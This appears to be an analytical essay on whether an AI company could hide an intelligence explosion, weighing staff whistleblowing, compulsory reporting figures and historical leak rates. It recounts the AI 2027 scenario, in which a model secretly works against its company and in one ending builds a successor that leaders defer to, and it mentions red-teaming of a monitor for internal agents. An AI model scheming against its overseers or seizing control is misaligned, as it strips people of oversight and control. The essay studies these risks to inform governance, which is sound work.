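Capital would be harder to raise in secret. Parikh estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as his main case. He notes that private investors have financed projects of roughly this size, such as the Channel Tunnel ($21 billion at current values) and the Gorgon gas project in Australia ($54 billion), and that OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. The top of his range is nearly 30,000 times the bottom, so the estimate rules out very little. The comparisons are also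 weak evidence that a secret project could raise as much, because people who invest in a tunnel know what they are paying for, and OpenAI could point to one of the most popular apps in history. If a company told its investors about a secret project, many more people would know.

Elsewhere in the essay, Parikh argues more convincingly that most of the data centres would be built before the intelligence explosion started. A company could raise the money openly, for ordinary commercial reasons, and later move chips from serving customers to research. It would need new secret funding only if the explosion required more chips than the company already had.

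Both authors accept that secrecy could be impractical if the strongest models had to learn from millions of conversations with customers, because the company would then have to keep offering its latest model to the public. Kokotajlo expects that such training will not be necessary and says he would be glad to be wrong.

### Replacing staff with AI

Parikh argues that AI systems would do most of the work in an intelligence explosion, and that it is much easier to make them keep a secret than to make employees keep one. This is a reply to people who think secrecy is impossible, who usually assume that hundreds of employees would know.

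Parikh asks the reader to imagine a scientist on a secret military project in North Korea who can't leave the site for years, takes regular lie-detector tests and is constantly watched. He thinks many autocracies would treat researchers this way if it were affordable and didn't make them much less productive. He argues that both conditions would hold for AI systems. They have no home to go to and no legal rights, and a company can record everything they read and write and then erase their memory.

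A very small group of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. The company could also use AI to watch the remaining employees and to limit what each of them learned about the rest of the work.

Parikh acknowledges that a company could record what an AI system does without understanding it, and might not be able to check whether its AI workers were doing their jobs. He also assumes that AI can replace engineers and researchers. This was only partly true by August 2026, when Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development work, under human supervision.

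Automation would also reduce employees' leverage. Employees who object to what their company is doing can stop working, and a company that depends on them has to take notice. Stix and colleagues point out that a company could train its AI systems not to strike. AI systems could in principle raise the alarm themselves. Kokotajlo lists whether they should do so among the decisions that the small group in charge would have to make, and in a secret project that group would have the most to hide.

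#### Whether the remaining staff would resist

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that people working on a secret project may fear superintelligence themselves and so have a personal reason to report it. The risk of being reported could also deter a company from starting such a project.

A reviewer of Parikh's essay doubted the plan for similar reasons, arguing that AI companies respect their employees' preferences and are slow to reorganise. Parikh found this reasonable but thought it would make little difference if senior leaders were determined.

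In *AI 2027*, a defence contract requires everyone who works on the company's models to get a security clearance. The company uses this requirement to sideline or dismiss employees who are sympathetic to AI safety, because they might blow the whistle. By then AI does so much of the work that the company can easily manage without them. This is a plausible weakness in the view that insiders would give early warning, since the people most willing to speak would be the first to lose access. But anyone dismissed would still know part of the secret and would have a grievance against the company.

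### What foreign spies would learn

Another objection is that foreign intelligence services would find out anyway, which would make secrecy less worthwhile. Many people who worry about AI security agree that they would find out. *Lock Down the Labs*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that the leading American AI companies treat security as an afterthought and are practically handing their key secrets to China.

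Kokotajlo also expects the Chinese government to find out, and he uses this to argue against secrecy. He argues that secrecy about AI would mainly keep information from the American public, much as the Manhattan Project's secrecy left Congress knowing less about the bomb than Stalin did.

Insiders who disclose a secret do not always warn the public. Some Manhattan Project scientists, such as Klaus Fuchs, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union, which had good reason to keep quiet about what it knew. A rival state that learned of a hidden acceleration today might publicise it to cause trouble, or it might stay silent to protect its source and copy the work. The risk of such leaks therefore weakens a company's reasons for secrecy, but it does not show that the public would learn anything.

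### Gradual progress and close rivals

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, raised a different doubt in the comments on Parikh's essay. He said a secret intelligence explosion seemed to require a sudden jump in ability, and he thought steady acceleration was more likely. He also expected competition to reduce the value of a lead, because cheap models can do much of what expensive ones do.

In a reply collected in *All of calebp's Comments + Replies*, Parikh argued that progress could be gradual inside a company and still look sudden from outside. If a company releases a model every six months and its internal progress doubles in speed, each release would contain a year's progress at the old pace, even though nobody inside had seen a jump. Gooen answered that slow, predictable acceleration would not feel very sudden to outsiders either, and that better models are not always much more useful.

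Parikh's reply shows how a gap could widen even if the company kept to its usual release schedule. Those releases would also give the public regular evidence of what was happening, so outsiders could probably tell within a few releases that progress had sped up, unless the company held its best models back.

Competition makes it harder for a company to keep its best model secret. If rivals release models nearly as good, the company has to release something better or lose customers. *AI 2027* gives one company a clear lead, but the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (early 2026) noted that several companies were competing for first place, and its new scenario put two rivals only one month behind the leader. A company in that position would have no nine-month lead to hide. But all the leading companies could hold back their best models at the same time.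 Parikh thought that perhaps three might attempt an intelligence explosion at once.

### How the public finds out in one scenario

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a model in January 2027, Agent-2, that can triple the speed of the company's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain decides not to release it. Only the team that built Agent-2, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials and many Chinese spies know what it can do. OpenBrain briefs the American government in February because the government is one of the few actors that could stop the company, and because officials might be displeased if they found out some other way. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outsiders, so it does not tell the British government about Agent-2.

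The public first hears of the breakthrough from OpenBrain itself. In July, rivals release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. The company responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releases a smaller version of its newer model, Agent-3.

By September the company has Agent-4, which makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Tests suggest that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company, and worried researchers circulate a memo. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public learns that Agent-4 exists.

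In response to the leak, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain jointly with its managers. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off after employees protest. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down. In the other, Agent-4 builds a successor with aims of its own, and by December company and government leaders are deferring to it.

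The whistleblower in this story acts quickly and people believe the warning, a better result than Kokotajlo's essay would suggest. The newspaper and Congress respond even though the president already knew about the project. But by then Agent-4 has been working for about a month, which at its pace amounts to roughly four years of algorithmic progress.

The whistleblower also acts on evidence that the model is dangerous. Staff have watched AI progress accelerate since January, but nobody has told the press. Real employees might likewise report a dangerous model but not an acceleration, since a misbehaving model is easier to recognise as wrong than fast research is.

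The scenario is fiction, and Kokotajlo helped write it, so it lends his essay no independent support. By its own account, its forecasts also become much less certain after 2026. It is useful mainly because it describes a sequence of events in enough detail for readers to argue with each step.

### The case for openness, and its cost

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI would be bad for humanity. He believed that announcing progress would make rivals race harder, and that the winner might then be someone who cut corners on safety or used AI to seize power. He thought the best protection was for responsible people to build AGI first.

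He changed his mind partly because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. He had also paid too little attention to the concentration of power. He thinks that in the chaos of a secret project, even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse their position, perhaps to avoid trial for earlier reckless decisions.

Kokotajlo would still keep the models' weights, the files needed to run them, away from terrorists. Otherwise he wants much more disclosure:

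- Chief executives would say publicly that a secret intelligence explosion would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to carry one out.
- Companies would publish the scores of their best internal models once those models passed agreed thresholds.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use.
- Each company would publish a safety case (a documented argument that its systems do not endanger the public) and keep it up to date. Employees could criticise it on social media without asking the company to approve their posts.

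He suggests starting with voluntary commitments and backing them with regulation or executive orders. He estimates, again as a guess, that ten to a thousand times as much brainpower would then go into studying the models and checking the safety cases. He describes the proposals as his current attempt and is less confident in them than in the rest of the argument.

Some readers of the essay objected that disclosing details of internal models would help competitors. It would point other companies towards the research that works, help them raise money, and let them train their own models on the outputs. The comparison with Soviet spies does not resolve this objection, because American AI companies probably don't spy on one another nearly as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project.

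A later post, *Beware delaying public deployment*, concedes much of the point, though it gives only its author's views. It says the biggest drawback of releasing models is plausibly that doing so speeds up other developers' AI research, which brings powerful AI sooner and shrinks the leader's advantage. It still concludes that the benefits are greater, and suggests that companies could block the use of public models for the most advanced AI research.

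One reader defended the essay by asking what a company would do with a longer lead, since secrecy improves safety only if the company uses the extra time for safety. The same reader thought that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening, while the wider public lacks a source credible enough to act on. If so, openness would give rivals less new information than the objection implies. Much then depends on Kokotajlo's belief that the companies are already racing nearly as fast as they can, but his essay offers no direct evidence for this.

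## The case for compulsory reporting and outside inspectors

Supporters of compulsory reporting think governments should not have to wait for an employee to risk their career. They would require AI companies to file figures about their own research at fixed intervals, much as listed companies file accounts, and have outside inspectors check the figures. To hide an acceleration, a company would then have to file false figures rather than just keep quiet, and some of its staff would know the figures were false.

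For this to work, there have to be figures that change when research speeds up, and they have to be hard to fake.

### Figures that would show an acceleration

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Chan works at GovAI, which researches how to govern AI. Ten of the measures relate to how much of the research AI is doing. The other four deal only with human oversight, for example by testing whether a company's safeguards would catch a model that sabotaged experiments.

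Each measure can also move for reasons that have nothing to do with automation, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading several together. These five seem the most useful for spotting an acceleration:

| Measure | What an acceleration might look like | What else could cause it | How sensitive the data is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split of computing power | Internal AI agents use more, relative to customers | Changes in demand, more efficient methods | High |
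| Capital share of research spending | Computing takes a growing share of the budget | Bigger training runs, dearer chips, waste | Moderate |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people do the same work | Funding, the job market, a change of strategy | Moderate to high |
| Staff surveys | Researchers report larger gains from AI | Novelty, changing expectations | Low |
| Compute efficiency | The same test score takes much less computation than a year ago | Better data, larger training runs | Low to moderate |

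A company divides its computing power among training, experiments, serving customers and running its own agents. If agents take over the research, the amount they use should grow relative to the amount that serves customers, a change that satellites and electricity bills would miss. The comparison matters because both amounts grow when a company simply gets bigger. Companies probably already track the split closely to control costs, so the main difficulty would be deciding which jobs belong in which category.

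The capital share is the percentage of research and development spending that goes to computing. If a company spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, its capital share is 75%. If it doubles the computing budget to run more agents and keeps the same staff, the share rises to about 86%. One very large training run could raise the share just as much, so an inspector would also need to know how the company used the chips.

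The number of researchers is a limited indicator of how far AI has automated research. Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each of them more productive while the work still needs them for tasks such as choosing the direction of research. Headcount could stay high or even rise until the last such task is automated, so a steady number would provide little reassurance and a sharp fall would come late.

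Surveys are cheap, and companies object to them least. They could cover how many hours a week AI saves researchers, or whether it could replace a newly hired junior colleague. But people judge their own productivity poorly. Anthropic's staff reported a mean fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, whereas METR later put the company's speed-up at about twofold. The two numbers measure different things, and surveys probably show the direction of change more reliably than its size.

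Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring progress directly. If a model needs half as much computation as last year's to reach the same test score, efficiency has doubled. A good estimate may require a company to train models it has no other use for. The measure also can't show whether AI systems made the improvements, but a government worried about a hidden acceleration would want to know about a speed-up whatever its cause.

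### Who would collect the figures and who would see them

Companies would have to collect most of this information themselves. Outside researchers could roughly estimate headcount from sites such as LinkedIn, and computing power from company spending. They could also write standard surveys and software that tracks how researchers divide their time.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop a confidential reporting system. They name four candidates for reporting: the split of computing power, the capital share, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert the research. The split is especially sensitive because competitors would learn from it how much computing power a company has and how the company uses it.

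They suggest that the system might use totals for the whole industry, which would protect companies' secrets but could also hide a change at a single company. Suppose five equally large companies each use 10% of their computing power for internal agents, and one of them raises its share to 40%. The industry average rises only to 16%, which could pass for ordinary growth. To catch one company pulling ahead in secret, a government would need figures for each company.

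*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) goes into more detail about what a company should report on the models it uses internally. Its definition covers any model that does important work on the company's research or core systems, even if customers can use it too. If the definition covered only models that customers can't use, a company could leave out a public model that was doing much of its research. OpenBrain uses the same kind of loophole in *AI 2027*.

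Among other things, they would ask a company:

- how its internal models differ in capability from its public ones
- what share of its internal AI use runs on these models, averaged over the previous month
- whether the models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days
- what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews
- roughly how many employees have access to the models, and how senior they are.

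The answer on capability would amount to a regular report on the gap between a company's internal and public models. Charnock and colleagues would prioritise this disclosure, along with human review of the training process, safety measures, and the company's plans for responding to worrying behaviour by its models. They chose these four partly because they would place little burden on companies. The share of AI use is not on their short list, although it could help a lot in detecting an acceleration.

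Companies would publish a general summary and send the sensitive details only to regulators or trusted evaluators, partly because a company that saw a rival shift its chips towards research might rush to do the same.

Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular, separate report to a section in the document that accompanies each new model, because a company that stopped releasing models would also stop publishing those documents. They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly. Earlier reports would matter during an acceleration because, at the pace of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, 90 days would bring about thirteen years of progress. But the company would have to notice the change and judge it significant.

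### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and regulates the most advanced AI models, already covers internal use. According to Charnock and colleagues, large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state quarterly summaries of these assessments, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 also has rules on whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act requires similar quarterly summaries, which are confidential.

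Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signatories report how they have used each model and how they expect to use it, including to develop other models. They also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

These rules cover activity inside the company, but they concern risk and do not require the company to report how fast its research is moving. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what companies should disclose about internal models. A company could triple the pace of its research, conclude in good faith that the risk was under control, and file a summary that did not mention the increase.

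Some companies have set their own thresholds. Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic's safety policy, which sets its threshold for automated research at compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". OpenAI has a threshold for models that, compared with how its researchers worked in 2024, help them as much as a very good mid-career assistant would. These thresholds give outsiders something to ask about, but they also give a company a reason to find that it is just below them, which makes an independent estimate more valuable.

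### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the terms as "police yourselves".

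The accord gave no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

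It is also unclear whether the auditors would look at the pace of research. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could check those controls thoroughly without asking how fast the company's research was moving. The auditors' quality is another worry. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors, though Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

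#### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In September it promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and had begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

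Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it does not publish everything itself because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Those details include some of the best evidence of an acceleration. An embedded evaluator can examine them and publish only its conclusion.

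Outside inspection has already worked once, in the sense that METR published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the doubled pace with the chief executive's calls to slow down. But Anthropic had invited METR in and had already published figures of its own, so this is weak evidence of how inspection would work at a company that wanted to hide its acceleration.

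Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal use across several companies. Such access allows a direct check on the gap between internal and public models. It would reveal less about pace, because a tester without the company's records can measure what a model can do but not how much it has sped up research.

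#### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to make some of this compulsory. Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote in a September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He called for embedded evaluators, cooperation between democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI, and coordination with China on safety.

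In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined an American law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the most advanced development. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one, but opposes a general pause.

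The speed limits would matter most for detecting a hidden acceleration. A regulator can't enforce a speed limit without measuring speed, so companies would probably have to report the figures that SB 53 does not require. The limits would also give companies a strong reason to understate those figures.

Congress has not passed such a law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans but could advance once Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, though the White House may resist.

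### How a company could defeat the system

A company that publishes figures voluntarily can stop. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for the main stage of training. Competition was reason enough to stop, even if they had nothing dramatic to hide. A company hiding an acceleration could give the same reason, so outsiders could learn little from its silence. A company can also stop giving evaluators access if that access depends on its invitation.

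Under a legal duty to report, a company could not stop reporting, but it could still choose convenient categories. It might count research agents as "evaluation" or "product testing", or report that people approve every important change even if they don't read the changes first. It could also avoid calculating its speed-up, so that it had no figure to hand over. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish may discourage companies from examining themselves too closely.

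Companies would also have a motive to lie. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that understates its automation because it fears government intervention. Charnock and colleagues think the incentive to mislead is weak, because regulators can use a company's published claims against it if those claims later turn out to be false. That argument is reasonable for a company that expects to face regulators for decades, but less convincing for one whose leaders think they are a few months from superintelligence, since they may expect to be too powerful to punish by the time anyone checks.

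Even honestly reported figures could arrive too late. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures show automation only after it has happened. They also describe a company that has automated nearly all its work, but one task still needs people, so progress is not much faster than before. When AI takes over that last task, progress could accelerate dramatically while the figures barely change, and a regulator watching for a big jump in automation would miss it.

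Inspectors can catch some of this. David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. But Rein knew which system to attack, while the inspectors at Dimona did not know where to look and missed an underground plant. The equivalent in an AI company might be a project with a misleading name, running on a cluster of chips that the inspectors had already seen.

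### Why reports and staff need each other

The best answer to these problems is to use compulsory reports and employees together. A report gives employees a definite claim to compare with what they see at work, and they can then tell inspectors which claims to doubt and where to look.

Reports would also give employees a clearer reason to speak, because a false statement to a regulator would break a rule even if the fast research behind it did not. Some employees could contradict a false figure without deciding to become whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could hire outside organisations to survey staff, and an employee filling in what seemed like a routine form might reveal that the official figure was badly wrong.

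Suppose a law requires quarterly figures, and a company with 100,000 chips reports that AI has made its research 1.3 times as fast and that internal agents use 15% of the chips. An engineer who schedules jobs on the company's cluster knows that the 15% figure is false. The agents use about 45,000 chips, but since July the company has labelled two thirds of their work "evaluation", which it reports separately.

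Without the report, the engineer could say little more than that there were a lot of agents, because they don't know how much faster the company as a whole is moving. With it, they can make a narrow claim that someone else can test, that the company reported 15%, the true figure is about 45%, and the difference is recorded under "evaluation". They can tell the inspector to ask for the August scheduling records and compare the evaluation jobs with the tests the company actually ran, so they don't have to take any documents.

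The inspector asks for several months of records so that the request doesn't point to the engineer. If the "evaluation" jobs turn out to be agents writing research code, the 15% is false. The speed-up of 1.3 could still be correct, because the agents might be wasting most of those chips. But the inspector has good grounds to ask for test results from recent internal models, work out how quickly efficiency has improved, and interview the researchers who use the agents. An inspector with only the report would have seen a plausible number and might never have opened the August records.

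The example assumes that the engineer has seen the report. If companies report their split of computing power to the government in confidence, as Chan and colleagues suggest, most employees will never learn what their company claimed. The secrecy that makes companies willing to report the figure would then also make a false one harder to catch. Baker and colleagues' scheme of regular visits avoids this problem, because employees see the declarations about their own work. A simpler remedy would be to publish a range, such as "between 10% and 20%". Competitors would learn fairly little from it, and the engineer would still know it was wrong.

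The company could also report the 15% without lying if the rules let each company decide what counts as evaluation. The engineer would then have no false statement to report. The regulator would have to define the categories itself and keep revising them as the agents' work changed.

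## How many people would know once AI does the research

Engineers can contradict a false report only if some of them still see the work it describes. People who trust staff to raise the alarm expect hundreds of potential witnesses, while Kokotajlo expects a few dozen. How much this difference matters depends on how likely each person is to speak up.

### A simple model of disclosure

Suppose that *n* people know about an acceleration, and that each has the same small probability *p* of disclosing it in any given month, whatever the others do. One person stays silent for a month with probability 1 − *p*. The secret survives *t* months only if all *n* people stay silent every month, which has probability (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). The chance of at least one disclosure is therefore

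1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

If *p*, the chance that any one person who knows will disclose, is 0.1% a month, or a little over 1% a year, then the chance of disclosure within six months is about 99.8% when 1,000 people know and 16.5% when 30 do.

The formula depends only on the number of people multiplied by the number of months, so the two can be counted together as person-months. Thirty people accumulate 180 person-months in half a year, while a thousand do so in less than a week. At this rate, the chance of disclosure reaches 50% after about 690 person-months, which takes a thousand people three weeks and thirty people nearly two years.

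The assumption of independence is again weak, because colleagues share contracts and equity, and managers can pick the members of a secret project for their loyalty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that managers have picked a group in which nobody would ever talk, and a 50% chance that each member would talk with probability 0.2% a month. The average is still 0.1% a month. With thirty people, the chance of disclosure within six months falls only slightly, from 16.5% to 15%. With a thousand, it falls from 99.8% to 50%, and telling another thousand people would hardly raise it. Shared reasons for silence therefore matter most in large groups, where somebody would otherwise be almost certain to talk.

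The probability *p* may also change with the stakes. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain much by exposing it. During an acceleration, someone who came to believe that the project endangered millions of people would have a much stronger reason to speak. But the same progress would make the company's shares more valuable, so they would also have more to lose by speaking.

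### Leak rates from past scandals

The best-known attempt to estimate a real leak rate is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which set out to show that hoaxes as large as a faked Moon landing would have come to light. Grimes used three secrets that people inside the institutions had exposed:

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
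|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes calculated the leak rate by assuming that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

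The paper is about secrets that have to last for years, though people cite it as proof that large groups can't keep secrets. With 1,000 people over six months, the chance of disclosure is 0.2% at the lowest rate. At the highest, it is about 10% by Grimes's formula and nearly 12% by the simpler one above. On these figures, a thousand employees would probably keep an acceleration quiet for half a year. The illustrative rate of 0.1% a month is about 50 times Grimes's highest estimate and nearly 3,000 times the lowest.

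The two formulas differ because Grimes treated the chance of at least one leak in a year as the expected number of leaks per year. A probability can't exceed one, so under Grimes's formula the chance of disclosure within six months can't exceed 39%, even if a million people know.

#### What the critics found

Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes's estimates are unreliable. Grimes could use only secrets that had come out, and nobody knows how many are still hidden, so the true leak rate may be lower. But he also counted the whole staff of each institution, as if all 30,000 people at the NSA had known about PRISM. Grimes acknowledged this choice, which he made to be generous to the conspirators. If only 1,000 had known, the leak rate per person would be 30 times higher. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody can say which is larger.

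Hagen also points out that a conspiracy can succeed even if it is later exposed, provided it stays secret for as long as the conspirators need. This matters a great deal for a hidden acceleration, which might need only months of secrecy.

Hagen also points out that in all three cases, the person who exposed the secret was not one of the conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, worked in the FBI laboratory and reported misconduct in which he had taken no part. This is more encouraging for those who count on staff to give warning, because the potential witnesses to an acceleration would likewise include colleagues who worked near the project and noticed something odd. But Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over several years before the scandal became public, so the leak rate may well be lower in the first months, while people are still trying to solve the problem internally.

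#### A group that shrinks

Automation could reduce the number of people who know a secret while it is still being kept. Grimes got this case wrong. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that for shrinking groups, Grimes's curves show the probability that a secret has already come out falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes and the journal's editor accepted the point, which doesn't affect the results for groups of constant size. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, adds up the risk over time instead.

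The same calculation can be done with person-months. Suppose that 1,000 people know at first, and that the company halves the group every month as AI takes over the work. That makes about 1,970 person-months over six months. If each person has a 0.1% chance of disclosing the secret each month, the chance that at least one of them does is 86%. About three quarters of the person-months fall in the first two months, so a company that automated its research this way would face most of its risk of disclosure early, before the acceleration had gone very far.

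The real risk would be somewhat higher, because people who leave a project remember what they saw. Grimes also expects that removing conspirators quickly would cause panic and disunity among the rest, which would make each more likely to talk.

A company could avoid this early risk by starting with a small group. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, notes that arguments that someone would talk do not rule out small conspiracies that never need new members. A project could grow without new members if it added AI agents instead of staff.

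### How the Manhattan Project kept its secret

The Manhattan Project shows how few people in a large workforce may understand what they are working on. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report that gives a peak of 125,310 employees. Turnover was so high that Wellerstein estimates the total up to August 1945 at about 485,000.

Few people on the Manhattan Project knew its purpose. *Life* magazine guessed in 1945 that a few dozen men had understood the whole project, and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. Most of the rest ran machines or put up buildings without knowing what they were for. Many learned what they had been making only when the radio announced the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the online history *The Manhattan Project*. The rules also restricted senior scientists. The physicist Henry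 Smyth, who ran two divisions, joked that he was not allowed to talk to himself.

The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports that security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks of secret information, or roughly one for every 300 to 400 people the project employed. Most seem to have been careless talk. When some clergymen in the South alarmed their congregations with sermons about the energy in uranium-235, investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

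The Manhattan Project's most serious press leak came in March 1944, when John Raper, a columnist for the *Cleveland Press*, wrote about a guarded city he had heard of on holiday in New Mexico. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints the article, which named Los Alamos and its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and mentioned reports of huge explosions. It also repeated a rumour that Oppenheimer was developing a beam to stop the engines of German aircraft. Officials prevented *Time* from following up the story. Readers learned that a secret laboratory existed and who ran it, but not what it was making. A newspaper story about a restricted project at an AI company could be just as accurate and still reveal nothing about the pace of its research.

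Some outsiders did find out. History News Network cites Wellerstein's view that the army's work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an open secret in Washington. The Soviet Union knew much more, from spies such as Klaus Fuchs. The project's security officers didn't realise this, and in 1944 they wrote that they had prevented any substantial loss of information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed without any spying that American journals had stopped publishing articles on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942.

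#### What the wartime silence implies

The Manhattan Project also allows a rough check on the leak rate. Suppose *Life* was right that about a thousand people knew the work involved atoms, and that they knew for an average of 30 months each. Then nobody told the American public about the bomb in 30,000 person-months. If each person had a 0.1% chance of doing so each month, disclosure would have been practically certain. Even at 0.01%, the chance of silence would have been only about 5%, so the true rate was probably lower.

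The table shows what these rates would mean for a secret that has to last six months, using the simple formula throughout:

| Leak rate per person | 30 people know | 300 people know | 1,000 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a month (illustration) | 16.5% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 0.01% a month (likely upper limit for the Manhattan Project) | 1.8% | 16.5% | 45% |
| Grimes's highest estimate | 0.4% | 4% | 12% |
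| Grimes's lowest estimate | 0.006% | 0.06% | 0.2% |

An AI company's staff would probably talk more readily than wartime workers, whose silence the official history attributed largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. Wartime newspapers also followed a censorship code, and modern employees can reach a journalist much more easily. But if only thirty people know the secret, disclosure within six months is unlikely at every rate in the table. If a thousand people know, the likelihood of disclosure depends almost entirely on the rate, which is unknown.

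### What is known about AI companies

AI research would be hard to divide as finely as the Manhattan Project. A plant operator could help enrich uranium by watching a dial, but a researcher who uses a powerful model for an afternoon learns a good deal about what it can do. A company that hides the model from most of its researchers can't use it to speed up their work, so it has a reason to let many people know about the model until its AI agents can do the research without them.

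AI companies limit which employees know about some projects. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had done this with new models. During the development of o1, a reasoning model code-named Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. But Reuters described Strawberry in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released the first version of o1. This one leak shows that such restrictions can fail, though it is weak evidence about secrets with more at stake, since OpenAI was going to announce the product anyway.

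A project that uses a lot of computing power is also hard to hide from the people who allocate that power. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that covert research could escape the audits they propose, but argue that AI companies don't let projects use large amounts of computing power without tracking what they produce. Someone outside the project would therefore know that it existed, though they might have been given a misleading description of it.

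Public information on the number of researchers is poor. The contributor lists that Baker and colleagues counted cover older models. Bodkin and colleagues list measures from Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent publications. These include staff productivity and how often people have to correct AI agents, but not the number of researchers.

OpenAI's total staff has grown alongside automation, from about 770 in November 2023 to about 3,000 in mid-2025, according to press reports. The total includes sales, legal and support staff, so it doesn't show how many people could recognise an acceleration. But these figures show no sign that automation had begun to shrink the company. Chan and colleagues forecast that automation could give companies a reason to employ fewer researchers, and that with radically fewer of them, a handful of people might decide whether to develop dangerous capabilities.

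### Whether the remaining staff would understand what they saw

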